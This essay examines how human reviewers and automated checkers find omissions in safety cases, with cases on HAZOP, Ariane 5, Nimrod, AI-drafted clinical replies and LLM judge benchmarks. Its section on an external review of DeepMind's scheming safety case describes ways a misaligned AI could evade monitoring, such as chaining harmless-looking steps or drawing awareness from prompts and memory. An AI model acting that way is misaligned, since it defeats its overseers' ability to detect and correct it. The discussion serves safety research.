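Safety engineers have a less formal method of the same kind, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), developed for chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team goes through a system part by part and combines each part with a property and a guide word. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, its flow and the guide word "too much". Other guide words include "no", "less" and "reverse". They are meant to stimulate ideas and start discussion, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016).

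The table applies four guide words to the flow in the pump's tubing.

| Guide word | During an infusion | While a nurse takes the tubing out |
|---|---|---|
| No | Blocked line or flat battery | No flow is what the nurse wants |
| More | Pumping mechanism out of calibration | Free flow |
| Less | Leaking connection | Flow should already be zero |
| Reverse | Pump placed far below the patient | Blood runs back into the tubing |

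The last column contains free flow. The table also reveals a fourteenth hazard, reverse flow, which the FDA lists but the pump's safety case omits. The team had to know some physics to fill in the table, but they did not have to think of free flow unprompted. This is a serious objection to the claim that finding omissions takes insight.

Someone still had to think of the last column, removing the tubing. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider every aspect of a pump's use, and gives drug loading, priming, programming and infusion as examples. If a team treated those four examples as a complete list, six components, three properties and seven guide words would give them 504 questions, none of them about removing the tubing. Adding that stage would add 126 questions, including the one whose answer reveals free flow.

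Published accounts of the method acknowledge that it depends on such choices. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), the team must first represent the system as parts and their connections, and experts must decide which properties matter. The HAZOP–UML paper warns that results may be questionable if the boundary of the study is unclear or there are too few guide words, and that success depends greatly on the analyst. New kinds of system make these choices harder. For example, the standard list has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. Checklists have a similar weakness, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) asks experts to review whether a checklist is sufficient.

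HAZOP also assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design. The pump's alarm is slow at low flow rates even when every part works as intended, so a team looking for deviations might not question it. A more recent method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts from a model of how a system is controlled, and somebody has to make sure that the model is right. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) notes that this method uses guide words too.

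The objection is therefore partly right. Systematic methods can find omissions that nobody would have thought of, and a program could generate and perhaps answer most of the questions. These methods still need a correct description of the system and its use. Producing that description takes understanding, or a machine that can do the same job, but the people who carry out the rest of the analysis may need much less understanding.

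### Understanding the argument and understanding the system

Describing the pump correctly requires knowledge of the pump and the ward, which familiarity with the safety argument cannot replace. A reviewer could explain how the evidence supports all twelve claims without getting any closer to discovering free flow. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to understand four things. The argument about omissions mainly supports requiring them to understand one of these, the system in its setting, and gives much less support to requiring them to understand the safety justification.

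Studying the argument first may even make omissions harder to find. A reader given a table of twelve hazards may check that each control works and then feel that the job is done, without looking for hazards the table omits. Leveson (2014), who advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, wrote on a mailing list for safety engineers that confirmation bias had caused errors in most of the published safety cases she had seen. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases but find the one about confirmation bias credible.

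*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion in the Nimrod inquiry that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers". He wanted safety cases to be about managing risk rather than assuming safety. But the Nimrod case was also full of errors, so we cannot tell from its failure how much harm came from assuming the aircraft was safe and how much from careless work.

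One inexpensive precaution is to have reviewers handle the pump, watch nurses use it and write their own list of hazards before they open the safety case, then compare their list with the manufacturer's table. A reviewer who has just watched a nurse change the tubing may already have written down free flow, which may be harder to think of after reading the table's twelve reassuring rows.

### Ariane 5

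On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was an error in software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had never caused such a failure.

Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart the countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

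The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

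The unstated assumption was that this number would stay small for the first 40 seconds of flight. That was true of Ariane 4 but not of Ariane 5, which used practically the same software. Checking the software against its specification would not have revealed the difference, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification.

Before the Ariane 5 launch, engineers had examined every operation that could cause this type of error and identified seven variables at risk, including the one that later caused the failure. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check this reasoning. The engineers left the variable that caused the failure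 unprotected because they were mistaken about how large it could become.

To notice the mistake, someone had to connect the new flight path with the limit of the 16-bit format, and the people who could have done so may each have lacked something they needed. An outside reviewer could have seen that some conversions were protected and others were not, but would not have found the reason in the code. The Board thought the volume of documents had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outsiders. The supplier knew the software but was working from a specification that did not include the new flight path. Engineers who knew the flight path would have had to learn about the format's limit, which the unit's specification did not list as a restriction on its use.

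A test could have revealed the problem without anyone noticing the assumption behind it. The Board concluded that feeding the unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the failure. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped this in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. This supports the reliable-checking view, since a routine test under realistic conditions would have exposed what the reviewers missed. But the people responsible first had to recognize that a unit with a good record on Ariane 4 needed testing for Ariane 5, and they judged the test unnecessary.

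A modern program might have found the error quickly if it had both the code and the flight path. With only the code and the specification, it would have lacked the flight path, as the supplier did. The accident also does not show that expert reviewers are generally poor at finding omissions. The Board noted that reviews in a programme of this size deal with thousands of problems. The problems that reviewers catch do not lead to inquiries.

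The Board recommended including flight-path data in specifications and test requirements, and having outsiders judge the substance of arguments instead of confirming that someone had done the checks. It also wanted engineers to identify every implicit assumption about the values the equipment provides, and to verify the range of every variable in the software. The last task is finite because a program can list all the variables in the code, but nobody has a similar list of the assumptions.

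## How well people who understand a system find omissions

Capable engineers overlooked the assumption that destroyed Ariane 5, but one accident cannot show how often such people miss such flaws. To measure that, researchers need to give documents with known flaws to reviewers who know the subject.

### Doctors checking drafted replies

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind. In a simulated exercise, twenty primary care physicians each saw 18 patient messages with replies drafted by an AI system, and could edit each reply before "sending" it (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*). Four of the drafts contained errors.

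Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two left out something urgent. One missed a patient's signs of a possible blood clot. The other gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment.

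According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four. Five noticed that the child might be seriously ill.

These reviewers were practising doctors, and the messages were of a kind they deal with at work, so competence in the subject did not ensure that they would notice an omission. The physicians may have known the signs of ketoacidosis but failed to think of them because, as Biro and colleagues suggest, a reader may stop considering other diagnoses once a draft offers a plausible one. Biro and colleagues also suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. To separate these explanations from ignorance, the study would have needed a second group of physicians who wrote replies without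 seeing a draft.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use. Asking reviewers whether a document seems safe may therefore be about as informative as asking people whether they understand how a zip works. People tend to overestimate that understanding, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about AI systems that check clinical notes, but it also reports how well physicians found errors. They were no better or worse at finding omissions than errors of fact, and caught roughly a quarter to a third of each. As in the earlier example with invented figures, a reviewer who finds both equally well adds less to an automated checker than one who mainly catches omissions. But the study had only two omissions and two errors of fact, so it is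 weak evidence about reviewers in general.

A group of physicians would have done much better than most of its members, because at least one physician caught each error. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the child's illness. If a clinic had picked two of the 20 at random to check that draft separately, both would have missed the illness 55% of the time. With five physicians, all would have missed it 19% of the time, and with ten, less than 2% of the time. These figures assume that one objection would stop the message, but in a meeting, nine people who see nothing wrong might persuade the tenth to drop the objection.

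### The Nimrod safety case

Unlike the physicians, who had the drafts in front of them, some of the people who signed off the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft had not read the reports it was based on.

A Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, just after refuelling in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed and collected in a compartment that also contained a very hot air duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no fire-extinguishing system. Manufacturers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was the best chance to find them.

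The safety case listed the fire as a hazard, although Haddon-Cave wrote that it missed the key dangers. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which identifies the fire as Hazard H73. BAE Systems, which did the first two phases of the work, never properly assessed H73 and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". The safety case also lacked a way of controlling the hazard. BAE Systems left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

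Three organisations were involved in approving this work:

- **BAE Systems** gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
- **The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team** signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision. The team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".
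- **QinetiQ**, the independent adviser, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The people who signed the Nimrod safety case had either not read it or read it carelessly, so they could not have understood it. The review found that the project team had "outsourced its thinking" and had never acted as an intelligent customer, the standard that ONR expects of nuclear companies. Nimrod is therefore poor evidence about how many omissions an informed reviewer misses. It is better evidence that a signature, even an independent adviser's, does not show that anyone understood the safety case.

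A rule that nobody signs while any hazard is open would have stopped the sign-off in 2004. A clerk could have applied it without knowing what the duct was for, provided that BAE handed over the full list of hazards. But the rule would have stopped working once the project team rated H73 "Tolerable", because the paperwork then looked complete. To see that the rating was wrong, somebody had to know that fuel could reach the duct.

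The RAF's own crews and maintenance engineers might have known, but nobody involved them in writing the safety case. Haddon-Cave recommended giving such people a major role in future. Their experience would probably have helped, but experience can also make a danger seem normal. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm, and many of those involved in the safety case assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was "safe anyway". The review says that a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, should have been a "wake up call".

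Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment had kept the team from identifying the fault. Army Technology reports that he called putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe a "fundamental design flaw". The danger is obvious to anyone once it is described this way, which suggests that the team lacked attention more than expertise, although H73 is easier to pick out after the fire than from a long list of unresolved hazards.

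### Six reviewers and one AI safety case

A review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows what informed people can find when they read closely and look for trouble. The case, which DeepMind published in 2025, is the one that the RobotCorp team started from. Its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming had two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developer's, would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
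2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed this argument. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. The group knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case. To guard against confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

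The team began by studying how safety cases work. Each member then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts. Next, the team followed a series of structured steps together. They examined the case's purpose and scope, checked its logic, built their own model of the system, and brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm. They also weighed the evidence, looked for counterexamples, and developed three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

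#### What was missing

The reviewers could not tell which system the safety case covered. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model together with its memory, tools and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. To continue, they drew up their own model of the system with 11 components, including the people who set tasks, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools and the monitors. DeepMind's tests had mainly examined one of the 11, the language model.

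This exposed a gap in the argument, because the surrounding software could supply some of the awareness and stealth that the model lacked in the tests. A model that knows little about its circumstances might learn about them from its prompts, or build up knowledge in its memory over many sessions. It might also evade monitoring by combining steps that each look harmless.

DeepMind had also left its main terms undefined, including "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness". The reviewers adopted their own threshold for severe harm, which was a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

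The reviewers' most important objection was to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. Its diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees.

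They offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, somebody had access to an important system and the usual controls failed, with no stealth involved.

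CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Neither incident was sabotage, so neither is direct evidence of what a scheming AI would need. But if ordinary controls can let through an honest mistake on that scale, a saboteur might get a similar change approved by making it look like routine work. That would take some stealth, though perhaps less than the most skilled humans have.

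Some of the omissions required much more knowledge to notice than others. The table gives a rough division.

| Missing from DeepMind's safety case | What a reviewer probably needs in order to notice |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case was meant to support | A list of what safety cases should contain |
| Definitions of the main terms | The same list |
| A log of hazards with their causes and severity | The same list |
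| A model of the system | The same list to see that it is missing, but knowledge of AI agents to build one |
| Awareness that comes from prompts and memory | Knowledge of how companies deploy AI agents |
| Severe harm that starts with an employee's mistake | Knowledge of how engineers use these agents |

One of the reviewers' scenarios illustrates the last row. An engineer gives a coding agent access to important systems, and the agent changes some settings. The changes pass the automated checks, and a colleague approves them. Later, under normal variations in demand, the new settings cause a failure that spreads through Google Cloud and disrupts airlines, hospitals and payment companies. The reviewers considered stealth and situational awareness helpful here but not necessary, so even perfect tests of those two abilities would not rule this scenario out.

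#### What the first reading found

Combined, the six lists of initial doubts already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed. The reviewers could tell on first reading that the safety case was incomplete. Those with more experience in AI, testing AI models and safety engineering identified more of the problems immediately.

This supports the claim that understanding helps people notice omissions, but it comes from the reviewers' impression of six people, without figures for each person. Experience of safety engineering may also have helped partly because experienced people know what a safety case should contain, and a checklist could tell a novice that.

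The structured steps added detail and evidence. For example, the reviewers found that nine of DeepMind's 11 situational awareness tests checked almost the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. They therefore counted about three distinct tests. They also judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others counted weakly against it. A reader might sense on first reading that the tests were narrow, but would have to go through them one by one to show how narrow they were.

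However, when the reviewers returned to their initial doubts at the end, they found several significant ones that the later, structured steps had not developed. One was that DeepMind had treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when the ability might be partial. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. A team that had started with the structured steps might have given these points little attention or missed them.

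#### How many of the objections were right

Biro and colleagues knew which drafts contained errors. Nobody has a similar list of the errors in DeepMind's safety case, so the reviewers' success rate and false alarm rate are unknown. DeepMind may have a hazard log and a model of its system that it did not publish. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or intended it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, and some of the gaps would matter much less in a research paper.

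DeepMind had little part in the review. Mary Phuong, lead author of its safety case, clarified the main claim before the project started. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind could also comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and several possible objections, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field.

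### Estimating what everyone missed

Comparing two teams' lists, as in the pump example, can suggest how much both teams have missed. The DeepMind review allows a rough comparison of this kind for defeaters. The reviewers list 20 and note that DeepMind had already identified ten. At least one of the other ten was not entirely new, because the reviewers objected to an arbitrary pass mark and DeepMind had itself called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Still, outsiders with limited information added several serious doubts to those DeepMind had published.

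This overlap cannot be used to estimate how many defeaters both sides missed, because the lists were not independent. The reviewers had read DeepMind's list before they made their own, so they were bound to include some of the same points. Their six initial lists would be more useful, because each person wrote one alone. A rule that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed could then give a rough minimum for the number of doubts that nobody raised:

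doubts nobody raised ≈ (doubts only one person raised)² / (2 × doubts exactly two people raised)

Suppose 12 doubts each came from only one reviewer, and another six each came from exactly two. The estimate is 144 ÷ 12, or 12 doubts that nobody raised. If only four doubts had come from a single reviewer and eight from exactly two, the estimate would be one. The idea is that when many doubts come from only one person, a seventh reviewer would probably find more. Barrett and colleagues do not give the six reviewers' lists, so nobody else can do this calculation for the DeepMind review.

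Even with the lists, the estimate could be far too low. It provides little information about doubts that would never occur to anyone on the team, and these six people had just studied the same material on how to review a safety case. Adding a seventh person with the same training would not help much with a blind spot they all shared, but a nurse or a maintenance engineer might help more.

No method gives a complete count of a system's omissions. Researchers who plant errors know exactly how many they planted, but they can plant only omissions they have thought of, and those may be easier for reviewers to find than the ones everyone has missed. Accidents sometimes reveal the harder ones. The Nimrod flew for decades before the fire revealed its flaws, and other hazards may never cause an accident.

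Direct comparisons of reviewers who do and don't understand a system also seem rare. Biro and colleagues tested only physicians, so their results don't show how much medical knowledge helped. A larger version of their study could add people with no medical training who had a list of danger signs, and physicians who wrote their own reply before seeing the draft. If the untrained people caught as many omissions as the original physicians, a list would achieve much of what people attribute to understanding. If the physicians who wrote first caught nearly all the omissions, understanding would be enough to catch omissions of this kind, provided reviewers used it before reading someone else's answer.

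## How well automated checks find omissions

Language models could spot a stray sentence in a long document well before they could reliably tell that a sentence was missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness using 4,302 poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. They deleted about a tenth of the lines, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. Models were scored out of 100, and scored high only if they listed most of the missing lines and few others.

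The best model at finding omissions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2. It scored 95.4 on numbers and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on code. Fu and colleagues also tested three models on poems and code with unrelated lines inserted instead of lines deleted. These models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions.

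The likely cause is the "attention" mechanism in these models. To process one piece of text, a model weighs how relevant every other piece is, and a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A reviewer can't do this without already knowing where the gaps are. The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for safety cases, where the omission may be a single hazard.

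Later models do much better on parts of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which is mainly about making such tests easier to reproduce, reports a rerun in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, compared with 72.7 and 96.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. On code, it scored only 45 with one set of instructions and 23 with another. With the first set, it found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed about 13 lines per document when fewer than four were missing, so most of its answers were false alarms.

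Some of the improvement came from how the researchers ran the test. Their first full run scored 71 overall, and the score rose to 96 after they split the work into smaller batches, added automatic checks and reran some batches. A low score may therefore reflect the test procedure as well as the model.

An ordinary file-comparison program could find nearly all of these missing lines, so the benchmark exposed a weakness in language models rather than a difficult problem. Reviewing a safety case is harder because no complete original exists to compare it with.

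### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues tested a task closer to safety review. AI "scribes" turn the conversation between a doctor and a patient into a clinical note, and a second model, called a judge, compares the note with the transcript. If the note omits an allergy mentioned in the conversation, a line-by-line comparison would not reveal the omission, because the transcript probably doesn't use the words a note would.

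The researchers first needed notes with nothing important missing. All 98 clinician-written notes they audited differed from the transcript in at least one material way, so they listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the notes to match. They then made flawed copies, each with one planted error. Removing every trace of a fact was difficult because the notes repeated information, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the team's checks.

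This produced 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a flawed one. In 298 pairs the flawed note omitted a fact, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered. The team tried eight judge designs, which varied in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times.

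The table shows how often the judges rated the flawed note below its clean version, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Instructions to the judge | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the transcript supports the note | 0.88 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Also check that nothing important is missing | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The judges in the first row unsurprisingly missed omissions, since nobody had told them to look for any. The second row is more worrying, because even judges explicitly told to look for missing information did only slightly better than chance.

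These figures also overstate how well the judges would do in ordinary use, where they would have no clean version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, the best of the score-based designs flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of clean notes, which a clinic would have to recheck.

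Fox and colleagues tried rewording the instructions and combining more votes, but these changes made the judges flag more or fewer notes without making them much better at telling which notes had gaps. The team found the same pattern when they repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model. However, one design then caught about 20% of omissions with false alarms on at most 3.6% of clean notes, so the size of the weakness depends on the model.

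### Turning an omission into a question

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing definite to look for. "Does this note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" has an answer that the judge can check. Fox and colleagues therefore built a process that turns the general question into many specific ones:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation.
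2. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how much each remaining fact matters.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is there.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The process flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. It caught 39.7% of the omissions that mattered most.

The team found a second method almost by accident, while using a program to repeatedly rewrite a judge's instructions in search of better results. The best version had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. This helped little at first because the judge had no room to reason before answering. With more reasoning time and the same instructions, the judge caught 36.9% of all omissions and 58.9% of the critical ones, with false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes.

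How a judge uses the list of facts matters more than whether it has one. On a smaller set of pairs, a judge that gave one overall score rated the flawed note below its clean twin 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Adding a list of facts to the judge's instructions raised this to 63%, and having it give a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. An overall score tends to hide a single omission because the totals differ so little. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

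More reasoning time helped some judges but was not a substitute for separate verdicts. It raised the plain judge's figure from 57% to 67%, but hardly helped a judge with carefully written instructions and eight worked examples. A judge with both the list and extra reasoning time reached 70%, well below the 79% for separate verdicts without extra reasoning. Reasoning also made judges better at spotting added and altered content, so the gap between how well they caught those errors and how well they caught omissions grew.

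Even the better method misses most omissions. If 20% of notes had an omission, about 14% of the notes that passed this check would still have one. The hypothetical human reviewer who caught 35% of flaws did about as well. Published detection rates for people range from about 25% to 92%, according to Fox and colleagues, and the higher rates come from easier tasks. The physicians who checked drafted replies were near the bottom of that range.

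Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and the physician who checked their results was a co-author. On ten notes where their process and the best ordinary judge gave different verdicts, the physician chose the process's verdict every time without knowing which was which. This result is encouraging but far from independent confirmation. They have published the pairs, instructions and judgements, so others can repeat the main experiment.

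### From clinical notes to safety cases

The method could be adapted to a safety case if reviewers had a substitute for the transcript. For the infusion pump, a program could extract hazards from the FDA's guidance, incident reports and design drawings, then check whether the safety case deals with each one. Like any comparison with existing lists, this would miss a hazard that none of the documents mentioned or implied.

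A safety case can also mention a hazard without dealing with it. In 57 of the clinical notes tested, the team removed a fact from its main place but left it stated elsewhere, usually under a different heading. The four-step process caught none of these omissions, and the other method caught four. Similarly, the pump's safety case might mention free flow in a description of older pumps but leave it out of the hazard table. A program that only checks whether the document mentions free flow would miss this omission. It should check whether the hazard table lists free flow, along with a control that prevents it and evidence that the control works.

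Looking for omissions can make a checker worse at finding false statements. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by how many of the listed facts they contained, the method correctly ranked only 66% of pairs with added or altered content, compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge. Adding an invented fact does not lower a note's score for completeness. A hospital would therefore need separate checks for omissions from the safety case and errors in its statements.

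It would also have to test the checker on realistic documents. Fox and colleagues tried their methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, using the thresholds they had set on their own pairs. The better method flagged 85.1% of notes with a known omission, but also 44.2% of notes in which a separate review had found no problems. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the review could have missed problems. After the team reset the threshold, the method caught 32.2% of omissions and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the other notes. Its earlier error rates had depended on each document having exactly one planted gap, but real documents have gaps in many places.

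### Models that add to everything

A reviewer can find many omissions by suggesting a lot of additions. Chen and colleagues proved that even a perfect judge cannot certify a list as complete, and they also measured how language models review lists. They took 240 sets of synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and added two wrong words to each set or removed two correct ones. They then asked models in the Qwen2.5 family what to change.

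| Model size (parameters) | Planted extras found | Planted omissions found | Words added to each unaltered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models found planted extras six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest model seems much better at finding omissions, but it also suggested five or six additions to lists from which nothing had been removed. Some of these may have been good suggestions, because WordNet does not contain every synonym.

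To remove that uncertainty, the team used lists with definite answers. They gave GPT-5.1 a set of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list of the words that supposedly obeyed the rule. The model found 94% of planted extras and 64% of planted omissions. But when the list was already correct, it still suggested removing something 64% of the time and adding something 54% of the time. Subtracting these false alarms leaves an advantage over indiscriminate editing of about 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for omissions. The advantage for omissions could be due to chance.

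False alarms matter because somebody has to investigate them. If a program flags 200 possible problems with a pump and three are serious, those three may be all the serious ones there are, but the engineers may stop reading after the first 50. A useful test of a checker has to include sound cases as well as flawed ones, and report how often the checker flags each kind.

Chen and colleagues also found that models were much better at judging whether an item belonged on a list than at writing the whole list. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 out of 1 for judging words against a simple rule, but only 0.67 for listing the words that obeyed it. With a little reasoning, it scored 0.98 on both. Claude Opus 4.8 had a smaller gap, which nearly disappeared with reasoning. The models could probably use the extra time to apply the rule to one word at a time.

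Reasoning helped less reliably when no simple rule defined the answer. The team asked models to write tests that would accept every correct solution to a programming problem and reject every wrong one. Reasoning reduced the gap between judging solutions and writing such tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for Opus, but brought no improvement for GPT-5.1. For the pump, a reasoning model might therefore do well if an engineer supplied all the pump's states and a rule about the maximum flow. That success would not show that the same model could do well when asked to "list everything that could go wrong".

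### Running a test instead of reading a claim

Reviewers of software can sometimes find a missing feature by running the program. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in real Python projects. Of these, 101 failed official tests that the reviewing models could not see. In 76 of the failures, GPT-5.4 had changed the code but left out something the task required.

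One task was to make part of Django, a widely used web framework, reject any value other than true or false. The new code checked whether a value was in the list "True, False", which looks right. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the code still accepted 1. A reviewer reading the code would have to remember this quirk to notice the mistake, but running the code with the value 1 would reveal it.

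Guo and colleagues chose AI reviewers that were older or smaller than GPT-5.4, so their results show how weak reviewers perform, not the best that AI can do. Given only the code change, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model accepted all nine omissions in a development set. The models could, however, check for a specific gap if someone else had identified it. In a separate test with 15 artificial omissions, telling them what might be missing raised Llama's detection rate from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%.

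When GPT-4.1 had unchecked suggestions about what might be missing, it caught 91% of the bad changes in the development set but also rejected 86% of the good ones. Results from the official tests were far more useful. With those results, GPT-4.1 and one other model correctly classified all 122 changes in a later test. A larger reviewer was not consistently better than a smaller one.

Reviewers do not normally have official tests, so the researchers tried to generate tests themselves. A model wrote a test for each change, and the researchers kept the test only if the unrepaired program failed it. They then ran it on the repaired program and passed unresolved cases to the small Llama model. The whole process caught 76% of bad changes but also rejected 66% of good ones.

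Passing one of these generated tests was very weak evidence that a change was correct. Only 30% of the changes the process accepted for passing were correct, compared with 26% of all the changes in the set. Failing was slightly more informative, since 82% of the changes that failed were bad, compared with 74% overall. The models could run tests easily but were poor at devising ones that separated good changes from bad.

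A hospital could test for free flow in a few minutes by hanging a bag of water above an empty pump and removing the tubing with the clamp open. Staff could see the water run out without understanding the safety argument. But if the same person or model that overlooked the hazard also chose the test, it would probably leave the tubing in place. Guo and colleagues used a separate model to write tests because a coding agent's own tests may miss the same problems as its code.

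### Safety cases and hazard analysis

There is much less evidence about safety cases themselves. In March 2025, Graydon and Lehman published a survey for NASA that found no evidence that language models could assess full safety arguments. The survey covered research that predates the newer models discussed here, so it does not show that today's models would fail.

In November 2025, Yu and colleagues took up the narrower task of using language models to review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into instructions for the models, and concluded that people still needed to refine the results. These criteria can reveal the absence of parts every assurance case should have, such as the definitions missing from DeepMind's safety case. It is harder to write a general criterion that reveals an unknown hazard in a particular pump.

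A program's ability to check every case is more useful in hazard analysis. A tool that Tetteh and colleagues published in July 2026 fills every slot in a grid, which removes one common cause of omissions: a tired team skipping a combination that seems unlikely. But like a table of guide words, the grid depends on a correct description of the system, because it covers only the components that users list. If the pump's engineers forget to list the clamp, the finished grid will have no blank to show that it is missing.

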